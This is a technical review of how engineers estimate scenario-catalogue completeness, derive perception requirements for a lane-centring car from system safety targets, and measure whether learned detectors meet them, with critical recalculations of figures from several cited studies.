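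Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, recommend this estimate for deciding when to release software, counting each user's encounter with a defect as an observation. It needs no separate operational profile, because encounters in real use already reflect how often each defect matters. But the estimate is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3 percent and the true value averaged 27.7 percent, yet the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53 percent of samples. A developer has only one sample, so in this case the estimate would have had a nearly 50 percent chance of being too low. With 100 encounters, it was high enough in 89 percent of samples.

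Small samples also make the estimate unstable. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example with 15 answers to one question, which fall into six meanings. Three of the meanings occur once, so the estimate is 20 percent. One more singleton would raise it to 27 percent, and one fewer would lower it to 13 percent. They propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 50 percent, more strongly when singletons dominate the sample. In this example, it moves the estimate from 20.0 to 20.4 percent, where the assumed true value is 21 percent. In their tests on artificial data, the corrected version estimated the probability of a new type about as well as plain Good-Turing, so collecting more observations looks like the better remedy.

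For the lane-centring car, suppose each observation is a ten-second clip of driving. An estimate of 0.5 percent then means one new type in every 200 clips, or 1.8 per hour. Most of these encounters would be harmless, but the estimate does not separate them from the dangerous ones. The target from Shahbeigi and colleagues is less than one departure from the safe area in 100 million hours. The car would meet it only if fewer than one in 180 million of these encounters ended in a departure.

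### How much data makes a catalogue complete?

In a related calculation, the team assumes how often a missing type occurs and works out how much data it would need to catch that type. If the type makes up one in 1,000 observations, the team needs about 3,000 observations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many draws a collector needs to get every coupon, extends this calculation to a whole set of types.

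Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied it to drone recordings of German highways. They trained a neural network to group three-second scenarios with up to nine vehicles, producing catalogues of 64, 128 and 253 categories. They then added an imaginary new category of a given frequency, scaled down the other categories' frequencies to make room, and simulated random draws until every category had appeared. The table shows how many scenarios they needed for 95 percent confidence.

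| Categories in the catalogue | New category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

In the first column, doubling the number of categories from 64 to 128 multiplies the data requirement by almost eight. This is probably because the draws must include every known category as well as the new one, so a very rare known category can determine the result. The figure of 29,986 is about what we would expect if the rarest of the 128 categories contained only one of the 9,841 training scenarios. Those 9,841 scenarios would be enough to call the smallest catalogue complete at a frequency of one in 1,000, but not the other two. Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to choose the number of categories.

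The figures are approximate because the team ran 100,000 simulations, while the formula for precision required trillions. They also don't describe natural traffic, since the team balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing lane to the left and changing lane to the right were about equally common. A more basic problem is that the network assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, even if it resembles none of them, so the catalogue cannot show that a type is missing.

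### What the estimates assume

Both calculations need an agreed rule for what counts as a new type. The Good-Turing estimate is 100 percent if every clip is its own type and zero if every clip counts as "driving". Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show this effect with data from wearable motion sensors. They first sorted 1,533 five-second recordings into 14 activities, then divided the activities by sensor tilt to get 44 states, and by movement intensity to get 78. With these finer definitions, a larger share of the same data fell in states with few recordings.

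Pal and colleagues' main result is that 95 percent of the probability lies in states with fewer than five observations, both for finely divided motion data and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. They present this as a Good-Turing result, but they calculated it by adding up the observed shares of the rare states. That method gives unobserved states a share of zero, so it measures how sparse the data are, not the probability of unobserved states. For a car, a sensible rule for sorting events into states might group those that require the same response and are about equally hard for the detector. The team should settle the rule before it starts counting so that it can't pick one that gives a reassuring answer.

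The observations also have to be independent. In one of the motion datasets, each recording overlaps the next by half, so a brief event can appear twice. If a team cuts its drives into clips this way, an event that happened only once may not count as a singleton, and the estimate will be too low. The same happens if a test driver goes back to film an unusual junction. A library of edge cases with one entry per type has the opposite problem, because every type is a singleton and the estimate is 100 percent.

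Finally, an estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. Ten thousand observations from summer carry no information about snow, so the data should come from the places and times in which customers will drive. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only customers' own vehicles can supply representative data. They propose reducing each drive to a sequence of labelled manoeuvres with measured parameters, which cars could send over a wireless link. They left open how to represent the resulting frequencies and correlations. A new kind of system also has no customers to supply this data before release, although data from cars with similar sensors would help.

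### Open worlds and heavy tails

Even a good estimate goes out of date. The National Academies describe many of the places where learned components work as open worlds, in which a system will meet new kinds of objects even within its operational domain. For example, a manufacturer may introduce a vehicle with an unfamiliar shape. Because the list of types keeps growing, earlier data cannot cover all of them, however much was collected.

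How quickly testing reduces surprises depends on how they are distributed. Suppose unlisted conditions affect 1 percent of driving. If there are ten of them, each affecting 0.1 percent, fixing five halves the problem. If there are a thousand, each affecting 0.001 percent, fixing even a hundred leaves 0.9 percent of driving affected. The second case is a heavy tail, in which many rare conditions together make up a substantial share. The coupon-collector argument is weaker when the tail is heavy. With 30,000 observations, a team can be 95 percent confident of having seen any given condition that has a frequency of one in 10,000. But it would still have missed, on average, 74 percent of the thousand rarer conditions, which together affect 0.74 percent of driving.

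*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if unknown hazardous scenarios have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of them to justify high confidence may be economically infeasible. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) similarly objects that ISO 21448 presumes developers can write complete enough specifications before deployment. Both objections are serious for a car meant to drive anywhere but weaker for a narrow ODD, and Gansch and Adee list restricting the ODD among the ways to prevent uncertainty. A lane-centring system limited to dry highways in daylight can still meet unexpected scenarios, but probably fewer of them. Gansch and Adee also conclude that developers can never completely disregard ontological uncertainty in an open setting, and they favour observation in the field to reduce it.

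### Independent lists

Before release, a developer can have several teams write the description separately. The National Academies recommend this for requirements, and consider good agreement between the teams an important sign that the requirements are valid. They also want the verification team to set its own data requirements. Elsewhere, they call for designers to combine bottom-up analysis of how the data vary with top-down analysis of the operational domain. One team could therefore start from recordings and another from knowledge of roads and accidents.

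The overlap between two lists also gives an estimate of how many conditions both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects independent inspectors overlook. Suppose one team lists 40 relevant conditions, another lists 30, and 24 appear on both. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 percent. If it found the same share of all relevant conditions, its 30 are 60 percent of a total of 50. The teams have 46 different conditions between them, so about four are missing.

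This assumes that every condition is equally easy to think of. Suppose 20 of the shared conditions are obvious, such as rain and darkness, and any team would list them. The teams' remaining lists have 20 and 10 conditions with only 4 in common, which suggests a total of 20 × 10 ÷ 4 = 50 less obvious conditions. The combined lists contain 26 of these, so about 24 are missing rather than four. Teams that trained together or started from the same ISO list will overlap even more, whether or not their lists are complete. High agreement is therefore much better evidence of completeness when the teams have different backgrounds and sources.

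A language model can supply another list with little effort, though engineers must then pick out the useful proposals. Repeated runs of one model may omit the same conditions because they share training data, so they are not equivalent to independent teams. A developer could test a model's usefulness by removing some conditions from a finished list, asking the model what is missing, and counting how many it recovers and how many of its other proposals are relevant. The removed conditions should come from incidents more recent than the model's training data, since otherwise the model might be recalling a published report.

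## How does a system's safety target become a requirement on the component?

An ODD defines where a detector must work, but not how well. Engineers have to derive that from a target for the whole car, such as one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Nobody can train a network directly to "leave the lane rarely", so they translate the target into limits on the network's output. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) calls a discrepancy between the intended function and the specified one a semantic gap. Each step of the translation can introduce one.

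### Level by level

Turning a system's safety target into a component requirement starts with defining failure. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) treats a car as unsafe once it is half a lane width from the centre of its lane. In a 3.7-metre lane that is 1.85 metres, when half the car is already over the line. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the car's whole outline to stay inside the safe area, which leaves 95 centimetres, about half as much room for error.

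Their requirements for the lane-centring car then run through three more levels.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Stays in its safe area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception (detector and tracker) | Sideways error above 0.66 m for no more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception (detector and tracker) | Extrapolation for no more than 0.94 seconds |
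| Learned component | Limits on position errors, false lines, missed lines and runs of frames without a detection |
| Trained model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, mean squared error below 0.66 m |

The step from the first level to the second allocates the risk among the system's parts. If any one of several parts can cause a lane departure, their failure probabilities roughly add up, so each part gets a share of the 10⁻⁸. Perception gets just under half, based on published failure rates for the components of automated vehicles. The rest covers the other parts, such as the controller and the steering.

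The limit of 0.66 metres comes from the safe area. A car steering by an estimate that is 0.66 metres off would still be 29 centimetres inside the line, so it could tolerate that error indefinitely. Larger errors must be brief. The component may go 94 frames without a detection, which matches the 0.94 seconds of extrapolation if the camera takes 100 images a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

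The perception requirement doesn't limit the size of a brief error. If the car's acceleration limit of 3 metres per second squared also applies sideways, a car steering at that limit would move 95 centimetres in 0.8 seconds. It could leave the lane after 80 bad frames, well under the 143 allowed. The 143-frame limit is therefore adequate only if the controller responds gently to a large error, and that response needs its own requirement.

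### What a requirement has to specify

Shahbeigi and colleagues propose replacing vague requirements, such as "the detector shall detect lane markings", with a template for specifying the size, frequency and duration of acceptable errors. The examples below are illustrative.

| Element | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Part of the ODD where the requirement applies | US highway in sunshine |
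| Condition | Circumstances in which it applies | Lane lines are visible |
| Metric | Property of the output to measure | Sideways error of the detected lines |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | Limit on the metric | At most 0.66 m |
| Input number | Frames over which to judge it | No more than 143 bad frames in a row |
| Probability of failure | How often the component may break the limit | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per run of 143 frames |
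| Confidence | How certain the claim must be | 95 percent |

The template makes omissions easier to see, but it doesn't provide good values. The term "visible" still needs a definition, for instance. A requirement on false lines uses a threshold of 30 centimetres so that debris and fragments of worn paint don't count as lane lines, but this wouldn't exclude a strip of road tar, which can be several metres long.

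Errors of the same type can also be more or less dangerous. Shahbeigi and colleagues consider a line placed too far from the car less dangerous than one that is missed, invented or placed too close. A requirement that counts all false lines equally does not reflect this difference.

### Recomputing the error limit

Readers can partly reproduce the calculation behind the model-level figures. Shahbeigi and colleagues want the probability of 143 wrong frames in a row to be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If errors in successive frames were independent, this probability would be p¹⁴³, where p is the share of frames that are wrong. A detector could then meet the target with p as high as 0.86, or about six wrong frames in every seven.

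Because errors tend to persist, Shahbeigi and colleagues instead assume that they become more likely as a run continues, by a factor of 1.05 per frame. They do not print the full formula, but their limit follows if the probability of an error in frame i is p × 1.05ⁱ, counting from i = 0, and the 143 terms are multiplied together:

p¹⁴³ × 1.05⁰⁺¹⁺²⁺…⁺¹⁴² = p¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

As published, this gives p < 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. But the growing term passes 1 after about 74 frames and reaches 27 by the last frame, so it can't be a probability. Capping it at 1 would raise the permitted p to about 0.24, so the published limit is about nine times as strict as the underlying reasoning requires.

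The limit on p also depends heavily on the growth factor, for which the study gives no measurements. A factor of 1.04 would allow p to be 0.053, and a factor of 1.06 would allow only 0.014. The safety target has much less influence. An hour contains about 2,500 separate runs of 143 frames, so a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per run permits about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, more than 300 times perception's share. The study does not explain how it got from the hourly figure to the figure per run, but correcting the mismatch would only lower p from 0.027 to 0.026. Because the requirement barely changes when the target becomes 300 times stricter, it is not really derived from that target.

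The final requirement sets the accuracy floor at 0.889 instead of the derived 0.973, which allows about four times as many errors. Shahbeigi and colleagues explain that they balanced the derived value against other safeguards in the design and against validation results. Other safeguards can justify a weaker requirement, but the derivation should then include them. If the validation results were the detector's own scores, the requirement is partly based on how well the component already performs, rather than on how well it must perform to control the hazard.

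For frames in which the detector reports no line, the calculation again assumes that errors are independent. The published limit is 0.798, and 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But a worn stretch of road can hide the lines for many frames in a row, so there is no obvious reason to treat these errors as independent when the others are not. With the same 5 percent growth, the limit would be about 0.083.

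Shahbeigi and colleagues then explored combinations of errors to set limits on recall (the share of real lines that the detector finds) and precision (the share of its detections that are real). A detector that meets both limits has an accuracy of at least 0.906, so the floor of 0.889 has no effect. But if there is always a line to find, a detector that only just meets both limits is wrong 9.4 percent of the time, well above the derived 2.7 percent.

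The last requirement limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, although a squared distance is measured in square metres. If the limit is 0.66 square metres, it permits a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the higher-level requirement allows. If the limit was meant to apply to the square root, it still restricts only an average, so a detector that was exact in half the frames and 0.9 metres off in the other half would pass.

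Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to a longer paper, which may resolve some of these points. This check is possible because they trace each number to the level above.

### Errors that last

A simpler model of dependence uses the probability s that a wrong frame is followed by another. An error then lasts 1 ÷ (1 − s) frames on average. If a share p of frames is wrong, the probability of 143 wrong frames in a row is p × s¹⁴². The table shows how large p can be, at 100 frames a second, if this probability must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

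| Average length of an error | Probability that it continues (s) | Permitted share of wrong frames (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.90 | 1 in 530 |
| 0.2 seconds | 0.95 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.98 | 1 in 95 million |
| Longer than any run | 1 | 1 in 1.7 billion |

Doubling the average length of an error from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds makes the permitted error rate about 2,000 times smaller. No realistic improvement in accuracy could compensate for that. Many real errors last only a frame or two, but a few last as long as the tar strip or glare that causes them, and these account for most of the risk. In the extreme case, where some input reliably triggers a failure, Shahbeigi and colleagues treat the failure as certain to persist and require the team to eliminate it during development instead of assigning it a probability.

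Simulations support the emphasis on duration. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) replaced the perception of a simulated self-driving car with a model that hid objects for random periods. When the car followed another vehicle, detecting that vehicle in more frames reduced collisions only until it was detected in about 75 percent of them. The longest period without a detection affected collisions much more. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated highway driving in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3 percent of runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as new and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

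Even short interruptions can be dangerous. Piazzoni and colleagues simulated a pedestrian crossing the road, with a detector that detected her in every frame but often lost track of her identity. As the probability of losing track approached 0.5 per frame, the car could no longer estimate her speed and did not brake, much as in Tempe. A vehicle straight ahead is in the way whatever its estimated speed, but the car needs a pedestrian's speed to predict whether she will walk into its path from the side. The right limit on detection errors therefore depends on how the rest of the system uses the detector's output.

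Writing the requirement for sequences from the start is one way to avoid assumptions about dependence. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) did this in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, for a car approaching a crossing at 60 kilometres per hour. The detector had to find pedestrians from 50 metres away, place them within 50 centimetres of their true position, and miss each one in no more than one frame out of five. They chose 50 metres to allow a comfortable stop, but a car braking at their assumed rate of 20 kilometres per hour each second stops in 25 metres. They don't explain this generous margin.

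They could not check the one-in-five requirement because they had no pipeline for evaluating detections across frames. Testing a requirement on sequences also requires recordings of continuous drives with every object labelled throughout, which cost more than separate images.

### Dividing the risk with a fault tree

Aircraft engineers often allocate risk with a fault tree, a diagram that begins with an unwanted event and branches into its causes. If any one cause is enough to produce the event, the event's probability is roughly the sum of the causes' probabilities. If several causes must occur together, it is the product of their probabilities, provided the causes are independent. A designer can work down the tree and assign each part a maximum probability of failure.

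Such trees normally include random hardware failures but not software errors, because a program with a bug fails every time the same circumstances arise. A trained network is also deterministic. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that it can still have a failure probability, because the images arrive at random. This probability is the share of images the network gets wrong, weighted by how often each occurs. The probability therefore depends on the operational profile, and a budget based on sunny airports does not apply to foggy ones.

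Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. Because pilots also watch for the signs, a failure counts as minor, and the target is 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. With an average of two signs per flight, this becomes 2 × 10⁻⁴ each time the aircraft taxis.

The next step is to calculate how long the system has to detect a sign. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking. The system has to detect the sign within 85 metres, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The design allows for 12 images in that time and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six.

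If the network misses a sign with probability p in each image, independently, the probability of seven or more misses in 12 is

C(12,7) p⁷(1−p)⁵ + C(12,8) p⁸(1−p)⁴ + … + p¹²

where C(12,k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds down to 0.1, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ and leaves a margin of four. A target that looked far beyond any neural network has become a recall of 90 percent, which is easy to reach.

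That result depends on assuming that images are independent, and Pai acknowledges that successive images of one sign are not. Suppose one sign in ten is badly faded, and the network misses the faded signs in every image but never misses the others. Its recall is exactly 90 percent, yet it fails to warn about one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Pai argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify them with real, dependent sequences. This defence works because the requirements still include the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Reaching 90 percent recall is a useful goal for the developer, but it is not evidence that the system meets that limit.

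The method also needs a complete tree and credible numbers for the other parts. Pai's calculation covers only missed signs, and he notes that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. Confirming a sign after fewer detections reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a full derivation would have to set the limits for misses and false alarms together.

### Contracts between components

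An assume-guarantee contract states what a component guarantees when specified conditions on its inputs and environment hold. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives an example with a stop-sign detector. A conventional program checks each image first and rejects those that are too dark, too noisy or show damage to the camera. The requirement on the detector can then assume a certain image quality and applies only to images that pass. When the program rejects an image, the car can enter a safe state.

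In this example, the detector is guaranteed to find a stop sign in 95 percent of frames taken within 80 metres of it, and to place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins describes how to derive the 95 percent from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, but gives no figures for the steps. Like a recall of 90 percent, this figure does not limit how many of the misses can be of the same sign.

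*The missing link* works through a contract with its numbers. It assumes that every other part of the car works as designed, and treats the permitted probability of a crash caused by perception as a risk budget, which it divides among hazardous patterns of error. The risk from each pattern is a product:

probability of the scenario × probability of the error pattern in that scenario × probability of a crash given both

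In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 kilometres per hour, using a lidar detector that runs ten times a second. The tracker keeps an object in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. In the worst case, a 0.48-second gap in braking then causes a crash. This gap adds five frames, for a total of 14 misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same limit but counts only misses within a region of interest.

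An approach to a stopped vehicle takes at most 55 frames. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2 percent of ordinary frames and 4.5 percent of crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error raises these rates to 6.7 and 11.0 percent. If misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 in 55 frames is then 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ for crowded ones. Weighted by how common each type of scene is, the total is about 10⁻⁴. With a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, the final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

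Crowded scenes make up about 4 percent of driving but contribute almost 90 percent of this bound. The detector did slightly better in them, but the test set had only 67 crowded frames, so the allowance for sampling error was large. The team therefore needs to collect more images of crowded scenes before improving the detector, which it could not have learned from a single overall score.

The final figure looks small because it is a probability per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, it amounts to one crash in about 126 hours. This crash rate is an upper bound based on cautious assumptions, including a stopped vehicle at every intersection, but a real safety target would be far stricter.

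The bound also depends on misses being independent, which *The missing link* concedes is implausible for unusual vehicles, since a detector may miss them in every frame. If the detector missed one stopped vehicle in 1,000 in every frame, the probability of the error pattern would be at least 10⁻³, ten times the calculated total. The paper proposes a separate calculation for unusual vehicles, but a team can do this only for the types it has thought of.

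Contracts are useful only if somebody recognises the assumptions, writes them down and checks that the other components meet them. In Tempe, a written contract would have exposed the path prediction's reliance on stable labels before the car drove anywhere.

### People as the standard

The other routes need numerical limits for conditions such as rain, frost or blur, and it is often unclear where to set them. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases the limits on human vision. If a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it must not affect the component's answers either.

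Hu and colleagues measured how much an image appears to change on a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to 1. They showed about 2,000 people online photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked whether the picture contained a car. Some photographs were unaltered, and others had one of eight changes, including frost, blur, noise and altered brightness. For each type of change, they found the point on the scale at which people's answers became significantly worse. For frost, this was 0.84.

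This gives two requirements. The component must be right as often on the altered images as on the originals, up to the human limit. It must also give the same answer before and after an image is altered, as consistently as it does when the change is barely visible. Testing the second requirement doesn't take labelled images, so it is easy to apply to large collections.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. Many of the shortfalls were small. One network's accuracy fell from 99.53 to 99.08 percent when the images contained noise. Best estimates for several others met the second requirement, but not with the required confidence, so the standard seems attainable.

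However, these requirements are not connected to a safety target, because they compare the component only with itself. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier meets the first requirement even though it is right on only a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones. A team would need to derive a separate limit on the error rate by one of the other routes. The method also considers each image separately and excludes changes over time, so it cannot limit how long an error lasts.

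The human limits apply to only one task and one kind of image. For frost, the limit dropped from 0.84 to 0.61 with a set of low-resolution pictures. A fifth-of-a-second look is a poor model of driving, because a driver watches the road continuously and can look again. Human vision is also not always the right standard. A radar should detect a vehicle in fog that hides it from people, and a camera that matches human vision in heavy rain may still be unsafe at 70 mph.

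For the lane-centring car, the method is best suited to defining the condition in the requirement template. A team could show people images of worn or wet markings and define "visible" by the point at which people begin to misplace the lines. The team would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own camera and ask people to mark where the lines are, because the published data only cover whether a picture contains a car.

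## Which measurements and data show that the component meets its requirement?

Once a team has set a limit on errors, it has to measure whether the component stays within that limit. Teams usually run the component on a test set and calculate a score, such as recall. That score is an average, so it depends on which scenes the test set contains.

### A separate estimate for each situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show how much we can miss by looking only at an average. They trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving images, and counted how many of the people in 10,000 validation images it found.

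| Situation | People found | People missed | Recall | CUBICS estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.227 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The detector found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. These 22 make up less than 0.1 percent of the total, so the pooled recall would still round to 0.653 even if the detector had missed all of them.

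The CUBICS method divides the ODD into situations, which are combinations of conditions such as weather and time of day. In each situation, it counts the successes r and the failures s, and calculates

estimate = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, which has a large effect only where data are scarce. For example, the test set contained a single truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Plain recall would be zero, but the CUBICS estimate is 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67. The high uncertainty means the team knows almost nothing about how well the detector finds trucks in these conditions.

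Herd and colleagues class fog at dawn or dusk as a situation where recall looks adequate but needs more testing. The evidence is worse than that. If the 22 detections are independent, the formula gives a 95 percent range of about 10 to 44 percent for the recall, well below the 65 percent in clear daylight. (They may not be fully independent, since several of the people could be in the same image.)

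To get an overall figure, CUBICS weights each situation's estimate by how often the situation occurs, as in the formula for an operational profile. In the experiment this gave 0.653 again, because the frequencies came from the same test images. The result was 21 times as uncertain as the pooled count because it now included uncertainty about the rare situations and about how often they occur. The separate estimates are most useful when the frequencies change. If 10 percent of the people a car encounters are in fog at dawn or dusk, recall drops to about 0.61. The National Academies describe the same problem in medicine, where an imaging system trained at a university hospital has a higher error rate at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

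The method relies on knowing which situation the car is in. When this is unclear, CUBICS splits the observation between the possible situations by probability. If the weather is clear with a probability of 0.8 and rainy with a probability of 0.2, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a failure in clear weather and 0.2 of a failure in rain.

To test the effect of mistakes, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day results into other situations. The estimate for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, rose moderately, but the estimate for fog was much more sensitive. By their formula, moving 1 percent of the clear-day results, about 42 people, into fog raises the fog estimate from 0.25 to 0.51. Splitting can have the same effect without any outright mistake, because a car that assigns fog a probability of 1 percent on every clear day also adds 42 observations to the fog count.

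In Herd and colleagues' formula, the uncertainty depends only on the number of observations. In this example, it falls from 0.083 to 0.030 as misfiled results accumulate, even though the estimate becomes wrong. Herd and colleagues report that the uncertainty increases in this situation, which would warn the team, but their formula doesn't produce that increase. A team using this method therefore has to check its weather labels as carefully as its labels for people.

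The arithmetic works when its assumptions hold. In a simulation of eight situations with known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 cycles. But a realistic ODD has far more than eight situations, and many of them will have little data. Each missed person also counts the same, whether close to the car and fully visible or far away and mostly hidden.

### Which errors affect the driving?

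Most detectors mark each object with a box. The standard score for a box is intersection over union, the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. Suppose one detector places a truck a metre too near and another places it a metre too far. Both boxes can get the same score, but the second is more dangerous because the car may brake too late.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, therefore give more weight to the parts of an object that are closest to the car:

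weight of a point = (distance to the object's centre ÷ distance to the point)^α

For an object that extends from 8 to 12 metres away, with α = 1, the near edge has a weight of 1.25 and the far edge 0.83. A higher α increases the difference. A related score checks whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car, and whether the box's nearest point is no farther away than the object's.

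In earlier simulations by the same group, a combination of this score and a standard one had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision, the most common detection score. Liao and colleagues also used the distance-weighted overlap to train the driving model SparseDrive, which reduced its collision rate by nearly 30 percent.

Other measures use different weights. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) considers an object's speed, orientation, distance and size, and the damage a collision could cause. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) leaves out hidden objects and rejects a detection if it places the object's nearest surface farther away than it really is by more than a set margin. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, which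 would suit the lane-centring car. However, it cautions that an offline score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

Somebody has to choose the weights in these measures, unless they are derived from the planner, the part of the system that decides what the car does. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this by inserting an imaginary object at a location and checking whether the planner's action changes. Repeating this over a grid of locations gives a map of where a missed object would matter. For a car that brakes for obstacles, the map shows a corridor along the car's path, with a length that depends on its speed. If the car is already braking as hard as it can, the map is empty, because another object would not change its action. The detections that caused the braking still need checking, since they could be false.

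Pham Cong and colleagues use the map to save computation. Their system examines the whole image at low resolution, then re-examines only the important regions at high resolution. On three driving datasets, it used about a quarter of the pixels of a system that examined the whole image at high resolution, and the two chose the same action in 97.5 to 98.7 percent of frames. A test team could use the same map to count only the misses that would change the car's action. The score would apply to one planner, so the team would have to recalculate it after changing the planner. The team would also need true labels. Pham Cong and colleagues compared their system with the high-resolution detector, so an object that both missed did not count as an error.

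None of these scores measures how long an error lasts, so the team has to record, for each real object, the longest run of frames in which the detector missed it.

### Do offline scores predict driving?

An offline score comes from running the component on stored data. In a closed loop, the component's outputs affect its next inputs. If the lane detector places both lines 10 centimetres too far left, the car moves left, and the next images come from a position that is rare in the training data. The detector may do worse there and push the car further off course.

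Offline scores can also mislead because they average over recorded driving, which is almost entirely uneventful and so contains few dangerous moments (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*).

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues found only a limited correlation between offline errors and successful driving in simple simulated towns, and proposed measures that correlated more strongly. Aich and colleagues tested these measures on harder routes. They created 82 variants of a model that drives from camera and lidar data, and ran them on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Each variant received a Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. The two measures from 2018 had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with this score.

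The paper's own measure reached a correlation of 0.69, which still accounts for only about half of the variation in driving (0.69² = 0.48). It gives more weight to errors on images where the model is uncertain, estimated by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the output varies.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for different planners. The traditional offline measure is the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove. Across seven planners, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 between this distance and the Driving Score, although the figures in its table give about −0.14. Both correlations have the expected sign, since a smaller distance should go with better driving, but with seven planners neither is distinguishable from chance.

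A newer offline benchmark, NAVSIM, did much better. It simulates four seconds of the planned path among recorded traffic and scores collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Its overall score correlated at 0.90 with the Driving Score across eight planners, though with so few, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Aich and colleagues found that the NAVSIM score predicted driving performance in their simulations less well than their own measure did, so it may not work equally well in all settings.

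An offline score that predicts the Driving Score does not necessarily predict safety, because the Driving Score penalises slow driving as well as crashes. NAVSIM's progress score had a correlation of 0.83 with the Driving Score, but its collision score had a correlation of only 0.45. The planner SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight planners but came fifth in the closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. A safety team should therefore compare offline scores with closed-loop collisions.

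*iPad* (2025) reports that, among 20 saved versions of a driving model, those with better offline collision scores tended to drive worse in the closed loop. This may be because recorded vehicles follow their old paths whatever the car does, so an offline test can count a collision that a real driver in the other vehicle would have avoided.

Closed-loop scores can mislead too. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) describes a version of its driving model, produced by accident, that avoided the road. This version never reached the staged hazards, so it got an exceptionally high safety score.

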